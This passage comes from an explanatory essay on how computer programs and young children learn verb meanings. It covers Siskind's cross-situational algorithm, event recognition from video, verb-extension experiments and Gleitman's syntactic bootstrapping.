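4. It counted the matching links and chose the verb with the most.

"Assassinate" scored 2 against "murder" and 1 against "kill". The program then recorded how the new verb differed from the old one. It found no difference between *Macbeth* and *Hamlet*, because both victims are kings. A comparison with a murder in *Romeo and Juliet* showed a difference, because that victim is not a ruler. Berwick hoped that more stories would widen "ruler" to political figures in general.

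The scores are low, and they may not capture everything about a match. For example, the program also paired "love" in *Macbeth* with "hate" in *Julius Caesar*. The summaries suggest that it did so because both feelings lead to persuasion. Lady Macbeth can persuade Macbeth because he loves her, and Cassius persuades Brutus to murder Caesar because Cassius hates Caesar. A learner that looks only at causes and effects has little other information to use.

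People had also given the program a list of categories (a king is a ruler, a knife is a weapon) and rules such as "if someone kills a person, that person is dead". A programmer chose which stories to compare, because the part of the program that would have chosen them was unfinished.

Berwick expected the method to fail on verbs of motion such as "run", which often have no interesting causes or effects in a story. It would probably do little better on "throw". If a boy breaks a window by throwing a stone, the causal links are much the same as if he had kicked the stone. Berwick suggested adding Jackendoff's primitives, such as GO for movement, but those don't distinguish throwing from sliding either.

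In 1977, Richard Granger had written an earlier program of this kind, FOUL-UP, which inferred the meanings of unknown words from the surrounding text. For example, someone who reads "cooked myself two grimps for breakfast" can tell that a grimp is probably a kind of food. According to Berwick, Granger's program had more trouble with verbs, because the way it represented a sentence depended on identifying the verb. Berwick's parser could at least represent who did something to whom before identifying the action.

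Both programs already knew most of the words they read. A child who is just starting to learn a language has no such advantage.

### Sentences paired with guesses

Two programs in Siskind's thesis, Maimra and Davra, started with no vocabulary. Each received nine short sentences, such as "John rolled" and "The cup slid from John to Mary". Each sentence came with three to six formulas for what it might mean, one of which was right but not marked as such. For "John rolled", the formulas included John being where someone else was, John moving, and John moving from one person to another.

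The programs looked for a single dictionary that would give every sentence one of its listed meanings. This is *cross-situational learning*, which narrows a word's meaning by comparing the situations in which people use it. Maimra had a fixed English grammar, but Davra had to learn two facts about word order along with the dictionary. Davra also succeeded with a small set of Japanese sentences, which have a different word order.

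From the English sentences, Davra found one meaning for every word, and one part of speech for every word except "from" and "to". But the meanings of the verbs were thin:

- "rolled": x goes along some path
- "ran": x goes along path y
- "slid": x goes along a path made up of y and z

These entries differ only in how the sentence describes the route. They contain nothing about turning over, using one's legs or staying in contact with the floor, because the formulas had no symbols for such things. Davra solved the problem it was given, but a person who understood "rolled" this way would also apply the word to walking.

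*A computational study of cross-situational techniques for learning word-to-meaning mappings* (Siskind, 1996) presented an algorithm that could handle thousands of words. It goes through the sentences once and ignores word order. For each word, it keeps a list of symbols that the meaning *must* contain and a longer list of symbols that it *may* contain. It adds symbols to the first list and removes them from the second until the two match.

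In Siskind's own example, the learner is partway through when it hears "John took the ball". It has three candidate meanings:

- CAUSE(JOHN, GO(BALL, TO(JOHN))): John made the ball come to him.
- WANT(JOHN, BALL): John wanted the ball.
- CAUSE(JOHN, GO(PART-OF(LEFT(ARM), JOHN), TO(BALL))): John moved his left arm to the ball.

The table shows what the learner knows about each word before and after this sentence.

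| Word | Must contain (before) | May contain (before) | Contains (after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John" | JOHN | JOHN, BALL | JOHN |
| "took" | CAUSE | CAUSE, WANT, GO, TO, ARM | CAUSE, GO, TO |
| "the" | nothing | WANT, ARM | nothing |
| "ball" | BALL | BALL, ARM | BALL |

The elimination goes as follows:

1. "Took" must contribute CAUSE, and the second candidate lacks it, so that candidate goes. The third contains LEFT and PART-OF, which none of the four words can contribute, so it goes too.
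2. The remaining candidate contains neither WANT nor ARM. The learner deletes both from every list, which leaves "the" with no content.
3. GO and TO appear in the remaining candidate, and only "took" can have contributed them, so "took" must contain them.
4. BALL appears once, and the word "ball" accounts for it, so "John" cannot also mean BALL.

The learner still has to put CAUSE, GO and TO together. "Took" could mean that x makes y go to z, or that x makes y go to x. The sentence has no word left to fill z, so the learner adopts the second meaning.

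This reasoning assumes that the true meaning is among the candidates and that each word has one meaning. The algorithm also assumes that a sentence's meaning comes entirely from its words and includes everything they contribute, so it can't learn idioms.

Even when all these assumptions hold, the algorithm may be unable to decide between "throw" and "propel". Suppose that whenever someone says "Mary threw the ball", the candidate meanings include both THROW(MARY, BALL) and PROPEL(MARY, BALL). PROPEL then stays on the list of symbols that the meaning of "threw" may contain, and neither symbol joins the list of those it must contain, so the two lists never match, however many throws the learner sees.

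Siskind assumed that perception, together with some understanding of other people, gives a learner a few guesses about what the speaker probably said, so the learner doesn't have to consider every true description of a scene. If those guesses sometimes include THROW without PROPEL, the algorithm can drop PROPEL. But then the important choice happens when the guesses are produced.

### Noise and second meanings

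The simple version of the algorithm fails when one of its assumptions is false. Suppose it is given "John lifted the ball" with the correct meaning, that John caused the ball to go up. It is then given "Mary lifted the ball" with only one candidate meaning, that Mary wants the ball. The only symbol these two meanings share is BALL, so the algorithm removes CAUSE, GO and UP from what "lifted" may mean and can't restore them. The error can then spread to other words in later sentences. Find-S was just as vulnerable to a single mislabelled example.

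A word with two meanings causes a similar problem. The meanings of "Mary left school" and "John hit Mary's left arm" share only Mary, so the algorithm would keep MARY as the only possible content of "left".

If no combination of known word meanings can explain a sentence, Siskind's full algorithm undoes the changes it made for that sentence and adds as few new senses as will make the sentence fit. Some of these are real second meanings, such as "party" for a celebration as well as a political organisation. Others exist only to explain a bad example. After every 500 sentences, the algorithm discards senses that have not helped to explain enough sentences.

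No collection of real speech came with formulas for its meanings, so Siskind tested the algorithm on invented words with random meanings. In the basic test it had to learn 95% of 1,000 words, with ten candidate meanings per sentence and no noise. At first it needed many occurrences of a word, but after about 4,000 sentences it learned most new words from one or two. Raising the number of candidate meanings from ten to 100 had little effect on how many sentences it needed. Noise and words with more than one meaning made the task considerably harder.

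The largest test had 10,000 words with an average of 1.68 senses each, and 5% of the sentences came with only wrong candidate meanings. After 1,440,945 sentences, the algorithm had learned 13,560 of the 16,800 senses (80.7%), along with 2,052 false ones. Siskind estimated that children hear between 800,000 and 12.6 million utterances while learning a vocabulary of about this size, so the amount of input was realistic.

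Siskind's 5% noise rate looks low for verbs. He chose it arbitrarily and never tested more than 20%, yet he cites findings that up to 49% of what children hear, and nearly a third of the verbs, do not concern the here and now. Not every such utterance is noise, because a child may still guess correctly what an absent event was.

The wrong candidates were also easier to eliminate than "propel" would be. They came from other random sentences, or from copies of one sentence in which each word had a one in four chance of being replaced. Wrong candidates produced this way will rarely accompany the same word every time, whereas every act of throwing is also an act of propelling. The simulations are good evidence that a learner can sort out thousands of words when the wrong guesses vary, but they didn't test wrong guesses that are true every time the word is used. Siskind claimed only to have shown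 that an algorithm could solve an approximation of the child's task, not that children use it.

### Programs that watched

Maimra, Davra and the 1996 algorithm all received their candidate meanings as ready-made formulas. Another program in the thesis, Abigail, was designed to produce descriptions of events from moving images. Siskind wrote his definition of "throw" for Abigail.

The program Abigail processed an animated film made of line segments and circles. For each frame, it received the position, orientation, shape and size of every segment and circle. The input didn't indicate which of them belonged to the same object, so the program had to infer this.

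It also had to work out support, contact and attachment, which are not directly visible. To do this, it simulated what would happen next:

- If an object falls in the simulation, nothing is supporting it.
- If a cup falls when the program removes the table from the simulation, the table was supporting the cup.
- If one object holds another up and only a connection between them would explain this, the program assumes that they are attached.

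Abigail needed some built-in physics for this, namely that solid objects do not pass through one another, things move along continuous paths, unsupported things fall, and the ground supports everything. Its physics was less accurate in some ways so that objects would never pass through each other, because even a small overlap could lead to a wrong answer about contact or support.

Siskind wrote Abigail's verb definitions himself, so the program did not learn any verbs. He could not simply connect it to Maimra or Davra, because those programs used formulas in Jackendoff's style, which describe causes and movements, while Abigail's descriptions required support, contact and attachment. The thesis therefore left learning verbs and watching events as separate projects.

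*Grounding the Lexical Semantics of Verbs in Visual Perception using Force Dynamics* (Siskind 2011, first published in 2001) described a successor called Leonard that worked with real video. A camera filmed a hand moving coloured blocks, and the program drew a polygon around each coloured or moving object. It then tested different assumptions about which objects were attached, which were at the same depth and which had unseen support. It rejected any arrangement that would collapse and kept the simplest of the rest.

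Siskind again wrote the verb definitions, this time for "pick up", "put down", "stack", "unstack", "move", "assemble" and "disassemble". In a simplified version of his definition of "pick up", a hand picks up a red block from a green one if the green block supports the red block and then, from the next moment, the hand is attached to the red block.

Earlier systems recognised events by patterns of movement. The pattern for "pick up" was a hand approaching a resting block, then the hand and block moving away together. Siskind argued that relying on such patterns makes a program too sensitive to the speed and angle of the hand. These systems also chose the best match for every video, so a video showing only half the movement might still count as picking up. Leonard could return no verb if none applied.

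Leonard could recognise an event without a perfect account of the scene. In one video of a hand picking up a red block, it inferred that the block was holding up the hand for about the first 13 frames, presumably because the hand had no visible support and the program had to explain why it didn't fall. It still identified the event correctly because the definition depended only on what happened to the red block.

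Leonard recognised these verbs because Siskind had already worked out what they meant and defined them using features the program could detect, such as support and attachment. Its success is evidence that these features are useful for describing events, but it does not show how a learner would discover that "pick up" depends on them.

### Learning the definitions from examples

Alan Fern, Robert Givan and Siskind took that step in *Specific-to-General Learning for Temporal Events with Application to Learning Event Definitions from Video* (2002). Their program learned definitions from videos labelled with the right verb, using Leonard's descriptions of support, contact and attachment. It received only positive examples.

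A definition in their system is a set of timelines that must all fit the event. Each timeline is a series of stages, and each stage lists relations that hold throughout it. The definition of "pick up", for instance, can require a stage in which one block supports another, followed by one in which the hand is attached to the block it lifts. Like Find-S, the learner starts with a very specific description of one video and generalises only as far as it must to cover the others.

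Fern and colleagues found that the learned definitions were competitive with the handwritten ones. The learner's definitions, like conjunctions, could not express "either this or that". This limit prevented a lookup table, but it also meant that punches would cause the same trouble. The learner also kept whatever all its examples shared, so a coincidence could end up in a definition. If the hand always picked a block up off another block, the learned definition of "pick up" might not cover picking one up off a table.

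David Bailey's doctoral thesis at Berkeley, *When Push Comes to Shove* (1997), describes a model that learned words for hand actions, such as "push" and "shove", from the signals that control the performer's movements. A fixed mechanism summarised each action as a small set of features, including hand posture, joint motion, force and goal. The learner received these features along with a verb.

Bailey's model began by treating each example as a separate sense of the verb. It then merged similar senses when the gain in simplicity outweighed the loss in accuracy, so he did not have to decide in advance how many senses a verb had. The model could name new actions, and could also carry out a command by turning a verb back into settings for a movement. Bailey demonstrated it on a handful of English verbs and on some distinctions that other languages make.

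Siskind's definition of "throw" left out force, but Bailey's learner received it as part of the input. A person who throws a ball also knows how hard they pushed and whether they meant to let go, while someone watching has to infer both. This information would distinguish a throw from keys slipping out of the hand.

### Where the assumptions sat

Berwick concluded that a learner must "almost already" know what it is going to learn. This fairly describes his own program and the others, although their designers put the knowledge in different places. If each program had been given suitable input containing only examples of throwing, its ability to tell "throw" from "propel" would have depended on where that knowledge was.

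| Program | Where the main assumptions sat | Could it tell "throw" from "propel"? |
|---|---|---|
| Winston's arch learner | the relations it could represent and the teacher's choice of near misses | only if the teacher added a near miss, such as a kick |
| Berwick's verb learner | causal links, given categories and a programmer's choice of stories | only if the two verbs had different causes or effects in the stories |
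| Siskind's 1996 algorithm | the candidate meanings | only if "propel" was sometimes missing from the candidates |
| Abigail and Leonard | built-in physics and handwritten definitions | yes, if the person writing the definition had done so |
| Fern, Givan and Siskind's learner | Leonard's relations, the form of the definitions and a preference for the most specific | probably, but the result might be too narrow |
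| Bailey's model | features of motor control and a preference for fewer senses | probably, if the features recorded the grip and release |

The last two programs could probably learn "throw" from throws alone because they keep what the examples have in common, such as a hand letting go.

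## How do children decide which part of an event a verb names?

Like the programs that kept whatever their examples had in common, children can learn too narrow a meaning for a verb, even though nobody gives them a list of features. A three-year-old who learns a new verb while a woman does something with one object will often not apply the verb when she does the same thing with another.

A child who hears "throw" can get the packaging problem wrong by including too little of the event in the verb's meaning, and think it means "propel", or by including too much, and think it means "throw a ball". Psychologists have mostly tested for the second mistake.

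### Why verbs are harder than nouns

Babies can pick out a ball as a separate thing before they know any words, so to learn "ball" they only have to attach the word to something they already notice. Gentner (2006), in *Why Verbs Are Hard to Learn*, calls this the *natural partitions* hypothesis. Events are not already divided in this way. A verb covers only some of the relations in a scene, and languages differ in which ones their verbs include. Gentner calls this claim *relational relativity*.

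Her main inspiration was the linguist Leonard Talmy's work on verbs of motion. He found that these verbs tend to include the manner of movement in English, the path in Spanish, and the shape of the moving object in Atsugewi, an indigenous language of California. English speakers say that a bottle floated into a cave, while Spanish speakers say that it entered the cave, floating. However carefully children watch the bottle, they still have to learn what verbs in their language usually include.

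If Gentner is right, children everywhere should start with more nouns than verbs. English-speaking children do, but not because they ignore actions. When Childers and Tomasello taught two-year-olds new nouns, new verbs and new actions to imitate, the children learned the actions fastest and the verbs slowest.

Korean and Mandarin are harder tests, because speakers often leave out the subject and object, which makes the verb more prominent. One questionnaire for Korean parents showed no noun advantage. Gentner replies with a study of Tzeltal, a Mayan language in which some verbs are as specific as "eat meat" and so might be easier to learn. Caretakers of five young children reported, using a checklist, that the children said an average of about 175 nouns and 133 verbs. This is weaker evidence of a noun advantage than it looks, because the checklist contained 283 nouns and only 207 verbs, so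 the children said about 62% of the nouns and 64% of the verbs. The researchers tried to list every word a young child might know, so the list may contain more nouns because Tzeltal children learn more of them, but the children's totals can't establish that.

Another theory, mentioned in *Referential transparency of verbs in child-directed input by Japanese and American caregivers*, is that verbs are difficult because people innately expect a new word to refer to an object and have no such expectation about events.

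Children can also keep misusing a verb long after they first say it. Gentner quotes a child of two years and nine months who said "I come it closer so it won't fall" while moving a bowl towards herself. The child had included causing the movement in the meaning of "come", although English has a separate verb for that, "bring".

### The same action with a different object

Imai, Haryu and Okada (2003), in *The role of object labels and familiarity in Japanese children’s verb learning*, use "throw" to explain what a child has to do. A girl hears the verb while her father throws a ball, and later she sees a boy throw a Frisbee to a dog. She should use the same verb for the boy's action even though the person and the object have both changed. Psychologists call this *verb extension*. They usually test it with invented verbs, so that no child has heard them before:

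1. The child watches a video of a woman repeatedly doing something unusual with an object, while the experimenter says that she is, for example, "neke-ing".
2. The child sees two more videos side by side. In one, the woman does the same thing with a different object. In the other, she does something different with the original object.
3. The experimenter asks which video shows neke-ing.

A child who picks the same action has extended the verb, and a child who guesses will pick it half the time. The table gives the percentage of same-action choices by Japanese-speaking children in Imai and colleagues' experiments and in a later experiment from *Object Similarity Bootstraps Young Children to Action-Based Verb Extension* (Haryu, Imai and Okada, 2011). Each percentage comes from 13 or 14 children. Where the table shows a range, it covers two groups, one of which also heard a name for the object.

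| Experiment | Original object | Replacement | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues | unfamiliar | very different | 26–31% | 55–56% |
| Imai and colleagues | familiar, such as a ball | very different | 44–48% | 62–73% |
| Haryu and colleagues | unfamiliar | very different | 25% | 39% |
| Haryu and colleagues | unfamiliar | similar in shape | 60% | 82% |

Naming the object made no reliable difference, so the children probably weren't just treating the new verb as a name for an object that lacked one. In follow-up tests to an earlier experiment by Imai and colleagues, three-year-olds also refused to apply the verb to the object when it was lying on a table, but accepted it when a different person did the same thing with the same object. Five-year-olds in the earlier experiment extended the verb to a new object.

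These results suggest that three-year-olds think the verb names the action and the object together. If so, neither test video matches the verb, because one has the wrong object and the other has the wrong action. They might then guess, which would explain scores near 50% but not scores near 25%. Haryu and colleagues consider whether three-year-olds think the verb names the object, or any action done with it. They also suggest that children may know the verb names the action but fail to recognise that action with a very different object, and so choose the video with the object they remember. The higher scores with similar objects fit this last explanation best.

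Imai and colleagues propose that children first drop the person from a verb's meaning and later the object. At 18 months, toddlers in a study by Maguire and colleagues (2002) would not extend a verb to a new person, even after watching four people do the action. But the order may depend on the kind of event. In an experiment by Kersten and Smith (2002), three-year-olds learned a verb for the way a bug-like creature moved and would not apply it to a different creature. Perhaps the creature mattered more to them because it was doing the moving.

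Small changes to the videos can also greatly affect children's results. *The development of using function word “zài” to learn novel verbs* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which Mandarin speakers did not reliably extend verbs until they were eight. The video began with a woman briefly holding an object. When the researchers cut that part, five-year-olds succeeded. Li and colleagues then tested 224 Mandarin-speaking children with their own videos. The children chose the same action 44% of the time at age three, 55% at four, 83% at five and 68% at six. Each child learned only two verbs, and the drop at six was not statistically significant.

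The age at which children "can extend verbs" means little unless we know what the video showed. The sentence around the verb also matters, at least for English-speaking five-year-olds, who succeeded only when the experimenter used the verb in a full sentence.

### Verbs for carrying

Children might extend verbs more freely once they have used them for a while. Ma, Golinkoff and colleagues tested this in *Using Verb Extension to Gauge Children's Verb Meaning Construals* (2021) with Mandarin, which has more than 20 verbs for carrying and holding. For instance, *bēi* means to carry on the back, and *tí* means to carry in one hand with the arm down.

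The researchers filmed a man carrying a bag in three ways for each of six verbs. For *tí*, his arm hung straight down in the typical video, was at waist height in the next, and stretched out horizontally in the atypical one. Two puppets disagreed about whether the verb fit the video, and the child pointed to the puppet they agreed with.

| Way of carrying | 30 adults who accepted the verb | 19 three-year-olds who accepted the verb |
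|---|---|---|
| Typical | 100% | 83% |
| Less typical | 97% | 54% |
| Atypical | 95% | 32% |

(The researchers left out one atypical video because 90% of the adults rejected it too.)

The adults agreed that a man with his arm stretched out was a poor example of *tí*, but they still called it *tí*. The children seem to have known that *tí* involves carrying something in the hand, but to have also required that the arm hang down. According to the subset principle, a meaning that is too narrow is the safer error, because hearing an adult say *tí* of an outstretched arm would correct it.

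Caution also makes sense in Mandarin, which has many verbs for similar actions. Ma and colleagues suggest that Mandarin-speaking children may still be working out how different two ways of carrying must be to need different verbs. But the typical videos probably also looked more familiar to the children, and the experiment couldn't separate typicality from familiarity. English-speaking two-year-olds in another study were similarly cautious. They accepted "eating" for an apple but not for a houseplant, while three-year-olds accepted both.

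Some evidence suggests that children are less cautious than this. Ma and colleagues cite a diary study in which one-year-olds seemed to extend their first verbs to new events. This may not conflict with the other evidence, since a diary records the events a child chose to talk about and misses those to which the child would have refused to apply the verb.

### Manner or result?

Throwing has a manner (the swing of the arm and the release) and a result (the ball ends up somewhere else). "Throw" depends mainly on the manner, while "break" depends on the result. A child who expected verbs to name manners would be unlikely to think that "throw" meant "propel", because propelling includes kicking, which looks very different from throwing. The same child would have trouble with "break", since people can break a plate by dropping or hitting it.

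Very young children seem to treat manner as part of a verb's meaning. Snape and Krott (2018), in *The benefit of simultaneously encountered exemplars and of exemplar variability*, describe a study in which 20-month-olds were less willing than 26-month-olds to apply "pick up" to someone who used a foot instead of a hand. The child's language soon affects how they interpret new verbs too. In a study that Ma and colleagues cite, English-speaking three-year-olds reliably took a new verb to name the manner of a movement, while Spanish-speaking children more often chose its path. This fits the idea that children learn from other verbs what a new verb's meaning is likely to include.

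Adults can also change a child's interpretation within a few minutes. Childers (2011) taught two-and-a-half-year-olds a verb while rolling a ball down a ramp into an opaque box, where it disappeared. Some children then heard the verb for other kinds of rolling, such as rolling the ball down a curved tube, and others for other ways of making the ball disappear, such as covering it with a cloth. When asked to act out the verb with various objects, the first group tended to repeat the action and the second the result. A third group, which had seen only the original event repeated several times, tended to recreate it with the same objects.

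*Prior Experience With Unlabeled Actions Promotes 3-Year-Old Children’s Verb Learning* (Aussems, Mumford and Kita, 2021) describes an experiment in which gestures had a similar effect. Three-year-olds heard a new verb while an actor sprinkled sand into the shape of a square. The experimenter either mimed sprinkling or traced a square with her hands. The children then chose between someone sprinkling powder into a triangle and someone placing pieces of paper to form a square. They chose the event that matched the gesture they had seen.

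Children of this age seem able to learn either kind of verb if they are given a hint about which kind it is. Varied examples are one such hint, although examples of throwing, however varied, cannot rule out the meaning "propel".

### Are varied examples better than similar ones?

Varied examples should help a child rule out verb meanings that include too much. If one person throws a ball and another throws a shoe, "throw" can't mean "throw a ball", and a learner like Find-S would remove the ball from its hypothesis at once. But Maguire and colleagues (2008) found that variety could also make learning harder. They showed children aged two and a half to three either four identical clips of one person doing a new action or four clips of different people doing it. The children who had seen only one person extended the verb more successfully. The researchers thought that the changing actors drew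 attention away from the action.

The size principle would not have predicted this. Four identical clips are one example shown four times, so they should neither widen nor narrow the meaning, while four different actors should make it obvious that the actor doesn't matter. But the principle describes how a learner should choose among hypotheses it already has. If a child watches four strangers in a row and never notices that they all move in the same way, the child doesn't have the right hypothesis to choose.

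Snape and Krott thought children might find the comparison easier if they saw both examples at once. They taught new verbs to 60 three-year-olds, in three groups of 20. One group saw a single video of a woman doing something with an object. Another saw two copies of that video side by side, and the third saw two videos side by side in which she did the same thing with different objects. Only the children who saw two different objects extended the verbs more often than chance. Seeing two copies did not reliably help, so the benefit came from the different objects and not just from having more to look at.

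Maguire and colleagues varied the person and showed the videos one after another, while Snape and Krott varied the object and showed the videos together. An experiment by Aussems and colleagues helps separate the effects of these differences, although they designed it to test whether children learn a verb more easily after seeing the action without hearing its name.

The researchers first showed 96 three-year-olds six people crossing a scene in odd ways, such as kicking up their straight legs. Nobody named the movements. The experimenter imitated each movement with her hands for half the children, and for the other half she made gestures that showed only surprise or excitement. The children spent five minutes decorating a wristband with stickers and then learned six verbs from videos of new people. Half of each group learned verbs for the movements they had already seen, and the other half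 learned verbs for new movements. To test each verb, the experimenter showed the children a new person making the named movement and the person from the lesson making a different one.

| What the child had seen before the lesson | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| The same movement, with a gesture that imitated it | 76% |
| The same movement, with a gesture of excitement | 52% |
| A different movement, with a gesture that imitated it | 51% |
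| A different movement, with a gesture of excitement | 51% |

Only the 76% result was better than chance. Seeing the movement beforehand made no measurable difference unless someone also drew attention to it. The imitating gesture left out the person's clothes, hair and surroundings, so in a sense the experimenter solved the packaging problem for the child. Winston's teacher helped his program in a similar way by choosing near misses.

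In a second experiment with 48 children, some saw two people making the same movement side by side, with no gesture. They later chose correctly 63% of the time, which was better than chance. Children who had seen one person and a gesture imitating the movement again scored 76%. So seeing different actors together can help. But neither experiment compared two different actors with two copies of the same actor, and Aussems and colleagues say the evidence on variety is still not clear-cut.

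The order of the examples may also matter. Gentner and her colleagues proposed *progressive alignment*, in which children first notice what two scenes have in common when the scenes look alike, and this practice helps them with scenes that look less alike. Haryu and colleagues tested the idea with 47 four-year-olds. After practice at extending verbs to scenes with similarly shaped objects, the children were better at extending a new verb to a scene with an object that looked quite different. This result also makes it less likely that the children in Haryu's first study simply picked the video that looked most like the original.

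A parent teaching "throw" might therefore do best to throw a red ball, then a blue one, and then a shoe. The parent does need to throw the shoe eventually, because otherwise the child will have no evidence that "throw" applies to anything besides balls.

### Do children watch the face or the hands?

Where children look might show whether changing actors distract them. Childers and colleagues recorded where children aged two to four looked while they learned two invented verbs, "gorp" and "snarf". For each verb, a child saw three events that the experimenter named and two that she did not. In one set, the named events showed a woman picking up a leaf, a stick and a rock so that each stuck to her open hand. In the unnamed events, she waved a leaf and twirled a stick on the table.

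The table shows the average time children spent looking at each part of the woman during an event, in seconds.

| Event | Hands | Face |
|---|---|---|
| First named event | 3.75 | 1.21 |
| Last named event | 4.08 | 0.76 |
| First unnamed event | 3.30 | 1.54 |
| Last unnamed event | 2.49 | 1.75 |

The children looked mostly at the hands from the start, which isn't surprising, since the hands were moving and took up more of the picture. As they saw more events with the same verb, they looked more at the hands and less at the face, but in the unnamed events they looked less and less at the hands. So by the age of two, children seem to treat a new verb as a reason to watch what someone is doing.

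But the woman's hands usually held an object, so a child looking at them could have been watching the action, the object or both. The eye tracker could show that children paid less attention to the person, but not whether they had separated the action from the object, which Imai and colleagues' three-year-olds found difficult.

The children did well when they had to point to a new example of the verb. Two-year-olds were right 72% of the time, three-year-olds 76% and four-year-olds 93%. These two-year-olds may have succeeded where many older children had failed because they had seen three examples with different objects or materials and had heard the verb in full sentences such as "She's gorping it!" The test was also easier, because it did not make them choose between the action and an object they remembered. In one test, for example, the wrong answer showed the woman waving a sticky note.

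### Which verbs do children learn late?

Experiments with a few invented verbs can't show which difficulty matters most across a whole vocabulary. *Quantifying the Roles of Visual, Linguistic, and Visual-Linguistic Complexity in Verb Acquisition* (Zhou, Tarr and Yurovsky, 2023) examined this question using 210 common nouns and 210 verbs, with photographs of each from a large labelled collection and Wikipedia passages containing each word. One neural network turned each picture into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each use of a word. The study used the distance between two lists to measure how different the two pictures or uses were.

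For a word with Q pictures, written as lists v₁ to v_Q, the visual *variability* is the average distance from their midpoint c:

variability = (1/Q) Σ ‖vⱼ − c‖

The researchers also measured *discriminability*, or how far the pictures for one word were from the midpoints for other words. They calculated variability and discriminability for the passages too. Pictures of the same verb varied more than pictures of the same noun, and different verbs were harder to tell apart than different nouns. In the passages, verbs were also harder to tell apart than nouns, but not significantly more variable.

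Their third measure, *alignment*, comes closest to Gentner's idea that what a verb includes depends on the language. If English verbs group events roughly by how they look, verbs with similar pictures should also appear in similar passages. With one picture and one passage per word, the true matching of pictures to verbs was better aligned than 59.8% of random matchings, compared with 75.6% for nouns. But when each verb had eight pictures and a well-established pattern of use in text, verbs scored nearly as high as nouns.

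Zhou and colleagues then used these measures to predict the age at which children typically learn each word. Children learned frequently heard words earlier, and verbs later than nouns. Among the other measures, visual variability was the best predictor, about as important as whether the word was a verb. Alignment and variability in text also helped. The researchers conclude that verbs are hard mainly because children must find what their many different instances have in common, not because of a general mismatch between English verbs and the way events look.

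The way they cropped the photographs makes that conclusion harder to interpret. The network was given only the object for a noun, but for a verb it was given an area that included everyone and everything taking part. Pictures of throwing would therefore vary with the thrower and the thing thrown, even if every arm moved in the same way. Children have to cope with this variation too, as the extension experiments show, but the measure doesn't show how much of it lies in the action itself. Still photographs also leave out movement, although the team found similar results with videos, and learning from videos was more efficient.

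Beating random matchings is also a fairly low standard, since a random matching might pair pictures of throwing with sentences about sleeping. Even with eight pictures and eight passages per word, the correlation between how similar two verbs' pictures looked and how similarly people used the verbs was only 0.095, compared with 0.175 for nouns. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a measure of the whole vocabulary may miss confusions between closely related verbs such as "push" and "pull".

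## Can watching alone teach a verb, or is the sentence needed?

Adults rarely say a verb on its own. They say "She's throwing it" or "Throw me the ball", and a learner may get information from the surrounding words that watching can't provide. English-speaking five-year-olds, for instance, extended new verbs only when the experimenter used them in full sentences.

In 1690 the philosopher John Locke wrote that children learn words when people show them a thing and repeat its name until they connect the two. The psychologist Lila Gleitman argued that this is not enough for verbs. In *The Structural Sources of Verb Meanings* (1990), she proposed that children also use the structure of the sentence as evidence of what a verb means.

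### Chasing and fleeing

A child can't tell from one chase whether a new verb means "chase" or "flee", and Gleitman argued that watching more chases won't help. Whenever hounds chase a fox, the fox flees. Hounds running at a fox that stands its ground aren't chasing it. The same problem arises with "buy" and "sell" and with "give" and "receive". The verbs in each pair differ in the speaker's point of view, which a child can't see.

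Whenever George pushes a truck, the truck moves, so every example of pushing is also an example of moving, just as every throw is a propelling. According to the subset principle, the child should start with the narrower meaning, "push". But Gleitman points out that children's first guesses tend to be of middling generality, such as "duck" rather than "animal" or "mallard".

Parents also don't always describe events as they happen. In recordings of mothers talking to children aged 13 to 23 months, Beckwith, Tinker and Bloom found that 55 of 566 sentences with "put" and 30 of 80 with "open" were not about the here and now. A parent says "Eat your peas!" when the child isn't eating them. A child who is throwing a ball when his mother suggests getting some duck for dinner might conclude that "get" means "throw" and "duck" means "ball".

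Pinker suggested in 1987 that a child could note some features of the scene each time a verb came up, and permanently discard any feature that a later scene contradicted. This is much like Find-S, and it has the same problem that a single mismatched scene would permanently remove a correct feature. Gleitman concludes that children must tolerate a fair number of mismatches.

She uses the same point to answer an objection from Pinker, who had told her that a situation sometimes suits only one verb of a pair like "chase" and "flee". People can flee a city without the city chasing them, and it is more natural to say that someone bought a Coke from a machine than that the machine sold it. She replies that a child who tolerates hearing "open" when nothing is opening will also ignore the occasional "flee" when nobody is chasing.

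A learner that weighs probabilities can tolerate errors and still learn from unusual cases. Each scene of fleeing without a pursuer would be evidence that the verb means "flee", and enough of them would settle the question. But the learner might wait a long time to see enough such scenes, while a single ordinary sentence could settle it at once.

### What the sentence adds

"The hounds are chasing the fox" and "The fox is fleeing the hounds" can describe the same event, but the subject is the pursuer in the first and the one running away in the second. If a child knows the words "fox" and "hounds", and knows that English usually puts the one who acts before the verb, then on hearing a new verb with "the fox" as its subject, the child can look for something the fox is doing and will conclude that the verb means "flee".

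*Syntactic bootstrapping* means using the sentence around a verb as evidence about its meaning. It works because the sentences a verb can appear in depend partly on what it means. "Laugh" normally comes with one noun phrase because laughing involves one participant, "smack" with two because smacking involves two, and "put" with three because putting involves someone who puts, a thing and a place. "Think" can take a whole clause, as in "think that it's raining", because people think about states of affairs.

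Linguists call such a pattern of phrases a *subcategorisation frame*, or frame. A single frame fits many verbs, but Gleitman estimates that each verb has 10 to 20 frames, and together they narrow its meaning much further. Anne Lederer and colleagues found that each of the 24 verbs mothers used most often with their children had its own distinctive set of frames. Verbs with similar sets also tended to have similar meanings. The mothers' frames accounted for about half the variation in adults' judgements of which verbs were alike.

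Gleitman came to the idea through work with Barbara Landau on how blind children learn words such as "look". One blind three-year-old understood "look" as exploring with the hands. When someone told her to touch a table but not look at it, she just tapped or banged it. When told she could look, she ran her hands over all its surfaces.

Having objects within reach when her mother said "look" does not seem to explain why the child took the word to mean exploring by hand. Landau and Gleitman checked recordings from before she used any verbs. The relevant object was within reach for 72% of the mother's uses of "look" and only 39% of her uses of "see", compared with 97% for "put" and "give". If nearness were the clue, "put" should have seemed a better word for exploring by hand.

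Many of the exceptions were in other kinds of sentence, such as "You look like a kangaroo in those overalls". When the researchers counted only simple patterns, such as "Look at this boot", the figures rose to 100% for "look" and 72% for "see". The child could therefore have used the sentence pattern to work out which scenes to compare. But the result rests on 34 uses of "look" and 18 of "see" by one mother, and Gleitman admits to "a little fudging" in how they divided the patterns.

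Cynthia Fisher and colleagues tested the idea with 16 four-year-olds. In one video, a rabbit ran across the screen with a skunk close behind. A puppet described the scene with an invented verb, and the children explained what the puppet meant. Half heard a sentence with the rabbit as subject and the skunk as object. Six of these eight said the verb meant running away, one said chasing, and one didn't answer. The other half heard a sentence with the skunk as subject and the rabbit as object, and all eight said chasing.

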